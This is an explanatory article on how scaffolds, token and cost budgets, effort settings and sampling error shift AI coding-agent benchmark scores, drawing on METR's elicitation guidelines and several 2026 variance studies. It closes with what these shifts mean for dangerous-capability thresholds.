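GPT-5.5 leads Fable 5 by 3.7 points in the developers' figures and by 0.3 points on the leaderboard when each model runs in its own developer's agent. When both run in Terminus 2, GPT-5.5 trails by 2.2 points. Each leaderboard score has a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so the two models are best described as tied. The gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grows from 1.6 points in Anthropic's figures to 5.8 in Terminus 2.

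The developers' figures are all higher than the leaderboard's, but special scaffolds can't fully explain the gap. R&D World reports that Anthropic ran its models in mini-SWE-agent, which is as simple as Terminus 2. Effort settings, time limits or hardware may explain the rest.

A developer's own agent doesn't always raise its model's score. The older Gemini 3 Pro scored 66.3% in Google's Gemini CLI and 74.4% in Terminus 2. The newer Gemini model scored 4 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI but 4 points lower in Terminus 2.

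Vals AI also found that two commercial agents scored lower than mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. The commercial agents also worked for a much shorter time. Claude Code cost about a third as much per task as mini-SWE-agent, and Codex about half as much. They may have lost points by stopping early, in which case a higher effort setting might have closed the gap.

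Rankings under a common protocol can also change when the tester revises it. Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. The software company Vellum quotes a version in which GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Artificial Analysis then replaced some of the tests and switched scaffolds from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent. Both models scored 53 afterwards, according to an announcement archived by the newsletter The Code. The new tests probably affected the scores more than the new scaffold did, but Artificial Analysis made both changes at once.

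### Equal settings and equal elicitation

According to an Epoch AI newsletter article, which gives its authors' own views, a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent is acceptable for comparing models, but testers need leading products such as Claude Code to find out what the best systems can do. The article warns against a third approach, adapting a scaffold to each model.

A common scaffold is convenient, and it also lets other people repeat the run. The tester doesn't have to decide how much work to put into each model. If one model then scores far higher, the gap can't come from a scaffold that only that model had.

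But the gap could still come from a common scaffold whose tool formats happen to suit that model best. Scores can also depend on the interface used to reach the model. Many testers use one standard interface for all models, yet OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer one. Even when a tester enters identical settings for two models, they may take effect for only one. Epoch AI found that a hosting service ignored the requested reasoning effort for an open model, so three supposedly different levels gave the same performance.

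Standardising can also remove features that customers would use. On GDP.pdf, the test of work with long documents, Artificial Analysis extracts the text and page images itself instead of using the developers' own document features. It argues that those features are not part of the model and can change with product decisions. This compares the models more directly, but a customer who uploads a file to the developer's product may get a better or worse result.

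Safeguards cause a similar problem. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because a weaker model answered some of the requests, including all of those on ProgramBench. Artificial Analysis therefore publishes how often safeguards intervene in its tests of coding agents. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* counts a blocked attempt as zero and scores an attempt that another model completes like any other.

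Adapting the scaffold to each model can remove many of these handicaps, but it also makes the score depend on the tester's effort, which readers can rarely see. Part of the resulting gain may be luck. Suppose a tester tries several equally good scaffolds and reports the best score, and chance varies each score with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of two scores will be about 1.1 points too high on average, and the best of ten about 3.1. A developer that tries ten variants for its own model and two for a rival's would therefore gain about 2 points over the rival on average, even if none of the variants was an improvement.

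### METR's guidelines

In 2024, METR published guidelines for eliciting a model's full abilities while limiting this kind of overfitting. The evaluator works with two sets of tasks, a development set for improving the scaffold and a test set for the final score. The guidelines sort the causes of failure into three kinds:

- **Spurious failures** have a simple fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a crash, or a prompt that accidentally cuts off the instructions.
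- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- **Trade-offs** have an easy fix for one kind of task that may do harm on another. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, but would make more mistakes if it checked less.

The evaluator corrects for spurious failures, even when they first appear on the test set, by either fixing the problem and rerunning the task or counting the run as a success. Real failures on the test set count as failures, provided the evaluator made a serious attempt to reduce them on the development set. The evaluator may use either approach for trade-offs.

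METR wants evaluators to use the best-performing version of a model or scaffold. They can run several versions and select the highest result, or explain why they expect the chosen one to do best. If the score on the development set is much higher than on the test set, the scaffold may fit the development tasks too closely. If the model fails many easy tasks, the elicitation may be poor. At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and ideally another team tries to prove them wrong.

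METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. It hoped that a small, experienced team could reach this level of elicitation within a month, but acknowledged in an overview that finding and correcting failures might take a lot of work.

METR's guidelines suit a risk assessment better than a ranking. Counting a refusal as a success makes sense if someone who stole the model could easily remove the refusals, but a leaderboard that did so would credit models for tasks they hadn't completed. Evaluators also have to judge which failures are spurious, and a model whose transcripts they read more carefully will have more of its failures fixed. To address this, METR asks evaluators to explain each failed run and let a third party review the explanations.

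A tester who wants to rank models could fix crashes, broken tools and formatting problems for every model while leaving prompts and strategy unchanged. These fixes are the least likely to be tailored too closely to one test, and they would remove some of the most arbitrary disadvantages of a common scaffold.

### Running each model in two scaffolds

Testers can avoid choosing between a common and a tuned scaffold by publishing results for both. Terminal-Bench does this for several models, and Epoch AI added Claude Code and Codex to its SWE-bench runs in February 2026. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also usually publishes both, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues note in their analysis of its data. Artificial Analysis keeps a separate index for combinations of model and agent, which fits Vats and Golev's argument that a model's name alone does not fully specify what is being compared.

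On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by at least 4 points in both set-ups, so a reader can be fairly confident that it is better at this kind of work. The order of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 changes between the set-ups, so the lead between those two depends on the scaffold or on chance. A single leaderboard would not show that the order changes.

It isn't always clear which scaffold counts as a model's own. For the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ran in mini-SWE-agent. A developer may also have several scaffolds of its own. The same page lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT on MBABench 2.0, a test of building financial models in spreadsheets.

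Commercial agents are also harder to control. Epoch AI notes that some set or adjust the reasoning effort themselves in ways that a tester can't correct or even determine. On its Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which uses results submitted by others, Epoch AI lists each model only with its best agent. This policy comes closer to each model's ceiling, but it favours models that people have tried in many agents.

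Running one model in several agents measures what the agents contribute to the score. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación* page compares Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Cursor CLI and OpenCode. This comparison can't rank models, but it gives an idea of how large a score gap between models has to be before a difference in agents is unlikely to explain it.

The cost seems manageable for many tests. The full set of Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs cost about $4,700 for Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model on Snorkel AI's page, and $600 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Running the tests with a second scaffold might roughly double these amounts.

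### Matching by tokens or by cost

Two models in the same scaffold may still use very different amounts of compute. A tester can give both the same number of tokens or the same budget, but equal token use doesn't mean equal cost. On Snorkel AI's page, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 58.2% using about 1.5 billion tokens each, but Astra's runs cost $3,300, more than five times as much as Sol's. The two models tie in a comparison matched by tokens, although the difference in cost gives a buyer good reason to choose Sol.

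The following example uses invented numbers to show how the choice can decide the winner. Model A costs $5 per million tokens and model B costs $1. Both score higher when they have more tokens for each task:

| Tokens per task | A's score | A's cost | B's score | B's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | $5 | 25% | $1 |
| 2 million | 48% | $10 | 34% | $2 |
| 5 million | 55% | $25 | 45% | $5 |
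| 10 million | 59% | $50 | 50% | $10 |
| 25 million | 61% | $125 | 53% | $25 |

If both models get 1 million tokens, A wins by 40% to 25%, and it also wins at every other token budget. If both get $5 per task, A can use only 1 million tokens and B can use 5 million, so B wins by 45% to 40%. With $10 each, B wins by 50% to 48%. With $25 each, A wins by 55% to 53%, because B gains only 3 points from its last 15 million tokens. The winner under cost matching therefore depends on how much money the tester allows per task.

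Tokens have the advantage that a price change can't alter the result. But they are not a uniform unit, because developers' models divide text into tokens differently and repeated text that a provider has stored costs much less than new text. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* page gives this price difference as one reason token efficiency and cost efficiency can diverge.

A limit on steps can favour different models than a limit on tokens. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had similar scores on Terminal-Bench 3.0, at 33.8% and 34.4%, but the Terminal-Bench team found that Sol used fewer tokens and took more actions. A tight token limit would therefore probably hurt Fable more, while a tight step limit would probably hurt Sol more.

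Cost is closer to what most people want to know, because a company and a criminal who rents access to a model both have budgets. But a price includes the developer's profit margin and can change overnight, many customers pay by subscription, and hosts charge different prices for the same open model. The public price may also be a poor guide to what someone who steals a model's weights pays for hardware and electricity. A tester who matches by cost should therefore publish the token counts and prices used, so others can recalculate the comparison later.

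### Publishing curves

A tester who publishes each model's score at many budgets doesn't have to choose a single budget. In the invented example, plotting score against cost would show B ahead at $5 and $10 and A ahead at $25. A buyer could look up the scores at the relevant budget, and somebody assessing risk could check whether scores were still rising at the highest budget tested.

The number of attempts can change how models rank in the same way. SWE-rebench tests models on recent programming problems. In early 2026 results reported by AI Productivity, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3% on a single attempt, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 62.3%. When a problem counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, Gemini led with 75.4% to Opus's 70.2%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 57 problems, so Gemini's five-attempt lead would be about three problems.

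Artificial Analysis already lists effort levels separately and plots scores against cost, which comes close to a curve. On its *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page, Claude Fable 5.1 scores 91.4% at maximum effort and 91.0% at the next level down, so a buyer can see that the highest setting adds almost nothing on this test.

Curves don't solve the problem of fit, since every point on them comes from a particular scaffold. If the scaffold tells the model its budget, as Epoch AI's does, the tester also needs a separate run for each budget. Runs with budgets of 1, 2 and 5 million tokens would use at most 8 million tokens per task, 60% more than the longest run alone.

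## Score shifts from settings compared with gaps between models

Changing the scaffold can leave a model's score almost the same or, in Starace's experiment on GAIA, move it by up to 28 points. Whether such shifts matter depends on how far apart the models' scores are. Several studies from 2026 examine many models and scaffolds together, so they can directly compare the effects of model and scaffold. They don't separate the effects of budgets or refusals.

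### Main effects, interactions and shares of variance

Suppose two models each take a test in two scaffolds. The table shows two invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Model | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold 1 helps both models | A | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| | B | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Scaffold 1 helps only model A | A | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| | B | 30% | 40% | 35% |

A model's main effect is its average score across scaffolds minus the overall average. The overall average is 45% in both outcomes, so A's main effect is +10 points and B's is −10. A scaffold's main effect is its average score across models minus the overall average. When scaffold 1 helps both models, its main effect is +5 points and scaffold 2's is −5. When scaffold 1 helps A but hurts B, both scaffolds average 45% and their main effects are zero, although each model's score still changes by 10 points between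 scaffolds. A change that depends on the combination of model and scaffold is called an interaction.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. In the first outcome, the models contribute 10² = 100 and the scaffolds 5² = 25, so the model's share of the variance is 80% and the scaffold's is 20%. In the second, the model's share is still 80%, but the other 20% comes from the interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which applies this method to medical tasks, adds the scaffold's share and the interaction's share to get a "harness share". This sum is 20% in both outcomes. It is a more useful measure of how much a score depends on the scaffold than the scaffold's main effect, which can be zero even when every model's score changes.

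### How much of the variation belongs to the model

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro's public set. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 problems, which left 642. To measure the effect of the scaffold, they ran three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Inkling, at their highest thinking settings. Each model attempted every task in three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent is a command-line scaffold that stops any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Each run could last up to 50 minutes.

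| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 97.1% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 88.5% |

The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7%, the scaffold 0.3% and the interaction 0.4%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between individual runs.

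Inkling's average is 8.5 points below Kimi K3's, even though the share is only 2.7%. The share is small because it refers to single attempts, whose success depends mostly on the task and on chance. A benchmark score averages over hundreds of attempts, and every model faces the same tasks, so much of that variation cancels out in a comparison of two scores. Of the variance explained by the model, the scaffold and their interaction, the model accounts for 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the interaction for 11%.

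Even that 80% depends heavily on Inkling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are less than a point apart on average. With only these two models in the calculation, the model's share drops to 33%, while the scaffold's rises to 17% and the interaction's to 50%. The scaffolds move the two models' scores exactly as much as before, but the models' averages are so close that small shifts make up most of the remaining variation. Some of those shifts are presumably chance.

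Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed results that many teams had submitted to public leaderboards. Bulut treated an agent's ability as the sum of contributions from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. The chance of solving a task rises with ability and falls with the task's difficulty. Across 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability and the scaffold for 38%.

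However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. If a company runs its private agent with only one model, we can't separate their effects on the score. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold with at least two models. In those runs, the model's share was 81% and the scaffold's was 14%. Because they covered only ten models and ten scaffolds, the model's share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where models and scaffolds overlap more, the model's share was 88%, with a range of 82% to 93%.

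These leaderboards cover models of very different ability, so the model is bound to account for a large share of the variation in scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the runs date from October 2023 to September 2026, and their scores range from 0.4% to 79.2%.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They estimated that average effects across nine benchmarks vary about as much between scaffolds as between models. The leaderboard's general and specialised scaffolds differ more from each other than Pi and OpenCode do.

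| Data | Model | Scaffold | Model–scaffold pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues, three models | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Dan and colleagues, without Inkling | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified, overlapping runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Hardy and colleagues, nine benchmarks | about 45% | about 46% | about 10% |

The rows for Dan and colleagues are calculated from their published results. The last row is calculated from Hardy and colleagues' estimates of how widely each effect varies. It leaves out effects specific to one benchmark, and its scaffold figure is very uncertain because the data contain only 13 scaffolds. Dan and colleagues' rows use plain success rates, while those from the other two studies use a scale on which a percentage point counts for more near 0% or 100%.

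Each row shows how much scaffolds matter in one collection of models and scaffolds, so no single row gives their importance in general. For two leading models released a month apart, the model's share would probably be much smaller than in Bulut's data.

### Scores and value for money

Gundlach and colleagues, who also used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, measured price-performance (how well an agent scores for what it costs to run) rather than score alone. They found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance than models did.

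The researchers first converted scores to a logit scale, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. On this scale, a rise from 94% to 95% counts for almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 51%. They then predicted each score from the benchmark and the cost of the run, which together explained 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffolds to this prediction improved it more than adding the models did.

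When cost is also used to predict scores, the choice of model explains much less, because strong models usually cost more and the price already predicts part of their advantage. Suppose one model scores 60% for $10 and another scores 40% for $1. If that is the usual return on spending, the difference in cost leaves little of the gap for the choice of model to explain. A scaffold that reached 60% for $1 would stand out because it scored well above what its cost predicts. In the most extreme cases Gundlach and colleagues found, a specialised scaffold matched a general one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

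On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 scored 97.5% in mini-swe-agent and 96.0% in Pi, but it used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. The choice between these scaffolds hardly matters in a study of scores but matters a lot in a study of price-performance, so the findings of Gundlach and colleagues and those of Dan and colleagues can both be right.

Gundlach and colleagues' result is also rough. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from one that happens to suit that benchmark. Their stepwise method reduces this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

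### Stable rankings and unstable scores

A scaffold may change every model's score without changing how the models rank. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) found that rankings were easier to predict than scores, in data covering eight benchmarks, 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations.

Ndzomga tested whether results on a subset of tasks could predict results on a full benchmark. In one test, Ndzomga held out all the agents that used one scaffold, selected tasks using the remaining agents, and predicted the held-out agents' full results. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predictions put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. They captured only 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when Ndzomga held out one agent at a time and other agents with the same scaffold could remain in the data. On a web navigation test called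 Online Mind2Web, the predicted scores for an unfamiliar scaffold were less accurate than guessing the average, but the predicted order was close to the real one.

Ndzomga counted each combination of model and scaffold as a separate agent. The result therefore shows that a few well-chosen tasks can rank these combinations, but not that two models keep their order when both move to another scaffold.

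Gundlach and colleagues tested whether models keep the same order when the scaffold changes, and the answer varied by benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the order stayed largely the same. On GAIA, a pair of models had only a 58% chance of keeping its order, compared with 50% by chance. On CORE-Bench, models that did better in CORE-Agent tended to do worse in Claude Code. Claude Code probably ran only Claude models, so this comparison may cover just a few closely related models. The leaderboard also usually has only one run per combination of model and scaffold, so chance alone would reorder some models with similar scores.

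Reversals were rarer in Bulut's data. Among 15 cases in which two models had both run in the same two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, the order changed in two, and the models' scores were close in both. This fits the rest of the evidence that a modest interaction between model and scaffold is enough to reorder similar models, but that models with very different scores rarely change places.

### One pair of models in three scaffolds

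*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually large reversal between two leading models of late 2025. The benchmark has 32 long scenarios based on real work, such as developing a board game in several stages. A scenario takes about a million tokens and 90 tool calls on average. A program or another model scores the results against a list of criteria. For 10 of the scenarios, Li and colleagues compared their own scaffold with Anthropic's and OpenAI's software kits for building agents.

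| Model | Authors' scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 53.5% | 58.7% | 56.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8% | 71.3% | 47.1% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3% | 45.9% | 46.9% | 46.4% |

GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6 points in the authors' scaffold and by 11.6 in OpenAI's kit, but trails it by 17.8 in Anthropic's. Averaged over the three scaffolds, the two models are practically level. About 70% of the variation in their six scores is interaction, meaning that it depends on the particular pairing of model and scaffold. If each model runs in its own developer's kit, Claude is ahead by 12.6 points.

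The most likely explanation is that Anthropic trained Claude with tools and prompts much like those in its own kit. Li and colleagues also suggest this but didn't test it. All three scaffolds were unfamiliar to Gemini 3 Pro, and its score changed by only a point.

Ten scenarios is a small sample, however. Suppose the gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude has a standard deviation of 30 points across scenarios, a plausible but invented figure. The standard error of the average gap over 10 scenarios would be 30/√10, or 9.5 points. GPT-5.2's lead of 6.6 points could then easily be due to chance, and Claude's lead of 17.8 points would be a little under two standard errors. On all 32 scenarios in Li and colleagues' scaffold, GPT-5.2 led by 56.5% to 47.7%, which makes its lead there somewhat more credible. They did not report results for all 32 scenarios in the other two scaffolds, so the size of Claude's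 advantage in Anthropic's kit remains uncertain.

### Judging a published gap

A reader who sees two published scores can check in three steps whether the gap between them means much.

**1. Estimate the sampling error.** A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its makers could have asked. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 77% on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond has a standard error of √(0.77 × 0.23/198), or about 3 points. With a different sample of similar questions, the score would fall within two standard errors, between 71% and 83%, about 95% of the time. The standard error of the gap between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, so two models near 77% would have to be more than 8 points apart for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

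This calculation is too cautious when both models answered the same questions and the tester published the result for each one. One can then count the tasks that only the first model solved, b, and those that only the second solved, c. The standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

The same formula applies to one model run in two scaffolds. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 6 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. The gap is 11 tasks out of 642, or 1.7 points. The simpler method gives a 95% margin of 1.9 points, so the gap could be due to chance. The paired method gives a margin of 1.5 points, which makes chance less likely. But Dan and colleagues made nine such comparisons, so one false positive would not be unusual.

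The best evidence of how far different settings could move the gap between two models is an experiment on the same test with similar models. Without one, Bulut's data offer a rough guide. A model's score in one submission differed from the average of its other submissions by 7.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 4.9 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If two models' scores shift independently by that much, the gap between them typically moves by about 10 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

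That is probably too much for two capable current scaffolds, since Vats and Golev found differences of only 0 to 8 points and the spreads on SWE-Bench Pro V2 were similar. It may be too little if one developer allowed a far larger token budget, which added about 12 points on some tests. Published scaffold effects also include random variation between runs. On 15 customer-service tasks in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points, but repeating one of Claude Sonnet's runs with the same settings changed its score by 13.3 points.

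If the gap between two models' scores is smaller than either the sampling margin or the plausible shift from settings, it does not show which model is better. A strict reader would require the gap to exceed the sum of the two, because both can change it in the same direction.

At the September launches, OpenAI reported a DeepSWE score of 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, a gap of 6.7 points on 113 tasks. The scores have standard errors of 4.1 and 4.4 points, so the gap has a standard error of 6.0 points and a 95% margin of error of about 12, which is larger than the gap itself. The true margin is probably smaller because Anthropic averaged five trials per task and both models faced the same tasks. But even if the margin were half as large, the gap would barely exceed it, and the developers' different settings could shift the scores by a few points, enough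 to account for the excess.

Dan and colleagues tested the same two models on SWE-Bench Pro V2, both at high effort and with the same time limit. Fable 5.1 solved 99.1% in Claude Code and Astra solved 96.9% in Codex. With 642 tasks and scores this high, the sampling margin is about 1.5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the 2.2-point gap. The simple formula for that margin becomes unreliable near 100%, though the more suitable intervals that Dan and colleagues published barely touch. However, the gap could come from the scaffolds, since each model ran in its own developer's scaffold and changing only the scaffold moved other models' scores on this test by 0.9 to 7.5 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Fable 5.1 solved 47 and Astra 46. The two tests also put the models in opposite orders, as expected if neither is clearly better at programming.

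### Generations, close rivals and danger thresholds

Differences between models a generation or more apart usually pass both checks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of Cybench's tasks on a single attempt in 2024, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran. The settings differed, but even a shift as large as Starace's 28 points would leave a gap of more than 50 points. In Bulut's Terminal-Bench data, the abilities of 25 models, estimated only from other scaffolds, correlated at 0.95 with their results in Terminus 2, so the scaffold hardly affects the broad order of a wide range of models. An exception is a test that gives a model almost no chance to show its ability. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 in Project Zero's scaffold, a larger difference than most gaps between generations.

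Models with similar scores are much harder to separate. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Coding Agents Have Converged* that changing the scaffold moved a single model's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 29.8 points, more than the spread of the leaderboard's top thirty entries. The top agents all solve the same 285 of the 500 problems and fail the same 51, so they can differ only on the other 164. Liu and colleagues recommend publishing tiers instead of ranks, and could support only two or three.

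Adding more tasks solves only part of this problem. Hardy and colleagues define the reliability of a model ranking as

R = M / (M + T/n + P/s + E/(n × s))

Here, M is the variance between models, T is the variance from models doing better on some tasks than on others, P is the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and E is the remaining variation. The test has n tasks and uses s scaffolds. An R of 1 means that new tasks and scaffolds would produce the same ranking, and an R near 0 means that the ranking gives almost no information about the models. As n grows, the terms with T and E shrink towards zero, but P/s stays the same. On Online Mind2Web, with two scaffolds, even an unlimited number of tasks would raise R only from 0.148 to 0.153, and the gain would be no more than about 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. Running both models in several scaffolds reduces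 P/s. Similar models are hard to rank however good the benchmark is, because R falls when M is small.

A company that will use Claude Code or Codex as sold may not need to separate the model from its scaffold. When Hardy and colleagues ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994, so a comparison of the products can be dependable even though it doesn't establish which model is better.

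When a score is close to a danger threshold, the shift from settings matters even if it leaves every ranking unchanged. Suppose three models score 45%, 40% and 30% on a test of a dangerous skill, and the first model's developer has set its threshold at 50%. A better scaffold that adds 10 points to each model changes no ranking, but it raises the first model to 55%, above the threshold. A scaffold's main effect remains in each model's score, although it cancels out when models are compared. Consistent with this, Hardy and colleagues found scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests for claims about absolute capability.

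Weak elicitation usually lowers a score, so a result far above a threshold, such as GPT-6 Astra's on the Virology Capabilities Test, is a warning even if the settings were poor. A score below a threshold is reassuring only if the gap is larger than the largest shift that better settings could plausibly produce. The typical shift is a fair standard for comparing rival models, but it is too lenient here because a developer that underestimates a dangerous skill may leave out safeguards the model needs.

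On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, Astra scored 45.4% even with refusals counted as correct, 8.6 points below the 54% threshold. Larger token budgets raised scores by more than 8.6 points on Humanity's Last Exam but hardly at all on HealthBench, though both are question-and-answer tests. The published score is not enough to tell which of the two ProtocolQA resembles. This uncertainty matters little for Astra, because it exceeded the thresholds on three related tests. If a model fell just short on all four, an 8.6-point gap would be too small to justify weaker safeguards without another run at a much larger budget.
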